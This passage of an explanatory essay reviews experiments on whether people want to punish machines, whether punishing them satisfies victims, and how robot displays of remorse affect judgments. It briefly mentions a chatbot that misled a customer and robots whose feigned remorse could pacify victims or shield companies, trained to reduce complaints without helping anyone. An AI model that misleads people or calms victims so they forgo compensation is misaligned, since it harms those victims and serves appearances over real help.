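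Participants who read about a machine also rated whether punishing it would work, from −2 to 2. On average, they doubted that punishment would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine (−0.75), though they thought the machine could learn from its wrongs (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55). Lima and colleagues consider these necessary for making a machine pay compensation or for punishing it under criminal law.

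Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish machines even though they don't expect it to work. The people who want punishment may partly be different from those who doubt it works, since people who expected punishment to deter or to achieve retribution wanted more of it (correlations of 0.34 and 0.28). But these correlations leave most of the variation in how much people wanted to punish unexplained.

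In a study by Lima and colleagues, participants who thought machines could learn from their wrongs were no keener to punish them than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.02). This gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that reforming the machine may be crucial to people's wish to punish it.

The comparison between machines and people has a flaw. Participants who read about a machine began by answering the questions about whether punishment would work, while those who read about a person did not. Those questions may have made the first group more lenient.

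### Less satisfying than punishing a person

People may want to punish a machine but feel no better after doing so. In a series of experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam found that participants thought machines could do wrong and punished them for it, but felt less sense of justice than when they punished people. Two follow-up experiments replicated only some of the findings, and Eng and Yam cautiously conclude that punishing a machine "does not consistently restore a sense of justice" compared with punishing a human.

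This is the most direct support for Danaher's suspicion that people who blame a robot will be unsatisfied. But punishing a robot could satisfy people less than punishing a person and still satisfy them more than doing nothing. Suppose victims rate their sense of justice at 2 out of 10 if nothing happens to the offender, 4 if a court destroys a robot and 7 if it jails a guilty person. When no person is guilty, the court can't achieve a 7 and has to decide whether the rise from 2 to 4 justifies destroying the robot.

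Eng and Yam also tested whether people were dissatisfied because punishing a machine fails as communication or because it fails as retribution. Research on human offenders suggests that punishment satisfies victims if the offender responds to its message. If victims mainly want to get a message across, a machine that acknowledged the wrong might satisfy them. If they want the offender to suffer, an acknowledgement wouldn't help unless they believed the machine was suffering.

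Punishing the manufacturer may not satisfy people either. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims can't simply choose to get satisfaction from something other than the apparent cause of their suffering. This is plausible for someone whose arm a robot has just broken, but less so for someone whose loan application a program rejected, since they may know the bank's name but nothing about the program. Lima and colleagues suggest testing whether punishing a manufacturer reduces people's wish to punish its machine.

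Dissatisfied people might also take out their anger on innocent bystanders, which would be close to the scapegoating that Danaher fears. Eng and Yam explored this only in a supplementary study.

There is even less evidence about language models. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 on whether people harmed by a language model feel better if its developer punishes it or if the model expresses remorse. Ungless and colleagues question whether the public would see deleting a program as punishment at all. Deletion would probably seem even less like punishment if other copies kept running.

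### What people want and what a machine deserves

These experiments describe what people want, and cannot show that a machine deserves punishment. Danaher recalls a scene from the British sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which the hotel owner Basil Fawlty thrashes his car with a branch because it has broken down. Treating robots like this might satisfy people's wish for retribution, but the robots wouldn't deserve it any more than the car did, and people would only be tricking themselves.

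In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2020) classes retributive intuitions as deontological, meaning they concern duties or rules rather than consequences. He offers a debunking argument against them, which casts doubt on them by explaining where they came from. Lima and colleagues cite him for the view that people could learn to control these intuitions. If so, a clear explanation of why nobody is to blame might do more to close the retribution gap than a symbolic punishment.

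Lawmakers still have a reason to care about what victims want. Ungless and colleagues argue that victims' emotional relief is valuable even if the machine understands nothing, and warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law ignores it. Lawmakers can therefore weigh this relief against other benefits, though Cogley would not accept a wish to see the wrongdoer suffer as a good reason to punish.

### A robot that says it feels guilty

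A show of remorse might give victims some of what they want without punishment. Five-year-olds in Vaish's study were more generous to a remorseful wrongdoer. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) tested how adults respond to a remorseful robot.

Their small humanoid robot told a story about a runaway train in a coal mine. The robot could have diverted the train and killed one miner to save four, but it did nothing and the four died. One version of the robot reported this matter-of-factly. The other looked down, lit its eyes blue and said that it regretted not saving them and felt "guilty and ashamed". The researchers showed videos of the robot to 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, and another 106 people met it in a Dutch laboratory.

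The display of remorse made the robot seem more capable of feeling, thinking and planning. Participants who saw the videos wanted little punishment, averaging 2.6 out of 7 in the American group and 2.2 in the Dutch group. Lee and colleagues tested whether the wish to punish depended on how much the robot seemed able to feel or think, but they do not report whether participants wanted less punishment for the remorseful version than for the other.

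They take the online results to suggest that people may punish a robot because it seems unable to feel, but their figures don't support this well. In the fuller analysis of the American data, participants who thought the robot could feel wanted to punish it *more*. The Dutch online data mostly show the same pattern. Based on the published coefficients, the effect reversed only for participants who rated the robot's ability to think and plan above about 5.4 out of 7, which was higher than the average for either version.

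In the laboratory, neither rating predicted blame or punishment. Compassion rose by 0.89 points among people who met the remorseful robot and by 0.32 among those who met the other robot. The display of remorse therefore affected people's feelings, but there was no sign that it affected punishment. However, the miners were fictional, and nobody in the study was a victim.

A better test would combine this design with Robovie's false count. Researchers could have a robot deny people a prize they had won, then have it express remorse, hand over the money, do both or do neither. They could measure participants' sense of justice as well as their wish to punish.

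Making a machine more human-like may also affect how people react to it. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026) reports two studies of software that manages employees. In the first, the software seemed less fair when it broke transactional promises, such as promises about pay, than when it broke relational ones, such as promises of support, especially if it had no human-like traits. The second study found no such direct effect, but when software without those traits broke a transactional promise, employees saw it as more rigid and therefore less fair. By contrast, *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022) found that workers were more spiteful to robot supervisors that seemed more human.

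### Comfort for victims or cover for companies

A company could benefit from either reaction. If a human-like robot calms its victims, they may complain less, and if it makes them angrier, they may direct some of their anger at the robot instead of the company. Danaher cites earlier research in which people held robots more responsible if they looked human or didn't explain what they were doing. He warns that manufacturers could design robots this way to escape blame, though makers of driverless cars would have little other reason to make the cars look human.

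*Hiding Behind Machines* reports that after a bad outcome, people judged someone more leniently for delegating the task to a machine than to a person. In Lima and colleagues' survey, participants also held the supervisor less responsible when the machine was fully autonomous, but they held the manufacturer and the other people or organisations involved more responsible.

Courts can reject the excuse. Ungless and colleagues mention Air Canada, which tried to distance itself from a chatbot that had misled a customer. The ruling made the airline as responsible for what the chatbot said as for what was on its website.

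Lee and colleagues suggest that when humans escape responsibility and show no remorse, artificial remorse might comfort people more than none at all, but they are unsure whether artificial scapegoats are morally advisable. The comfort could be real even if the robot feels nothing. The danger is that a victim comforted by a robot may not ask for compensation or an inquiry.

A display of remorse is easier to defend if it comes with practical help. A delivery robot that knocks somebody over could call an ambulance, save its recording of the accident, name the company responsible and explain how to make a claim. It could also say sorry, but its designers shouldn't reward it for reducing complaints, because that would train it to calm victims whether or not they got any help.
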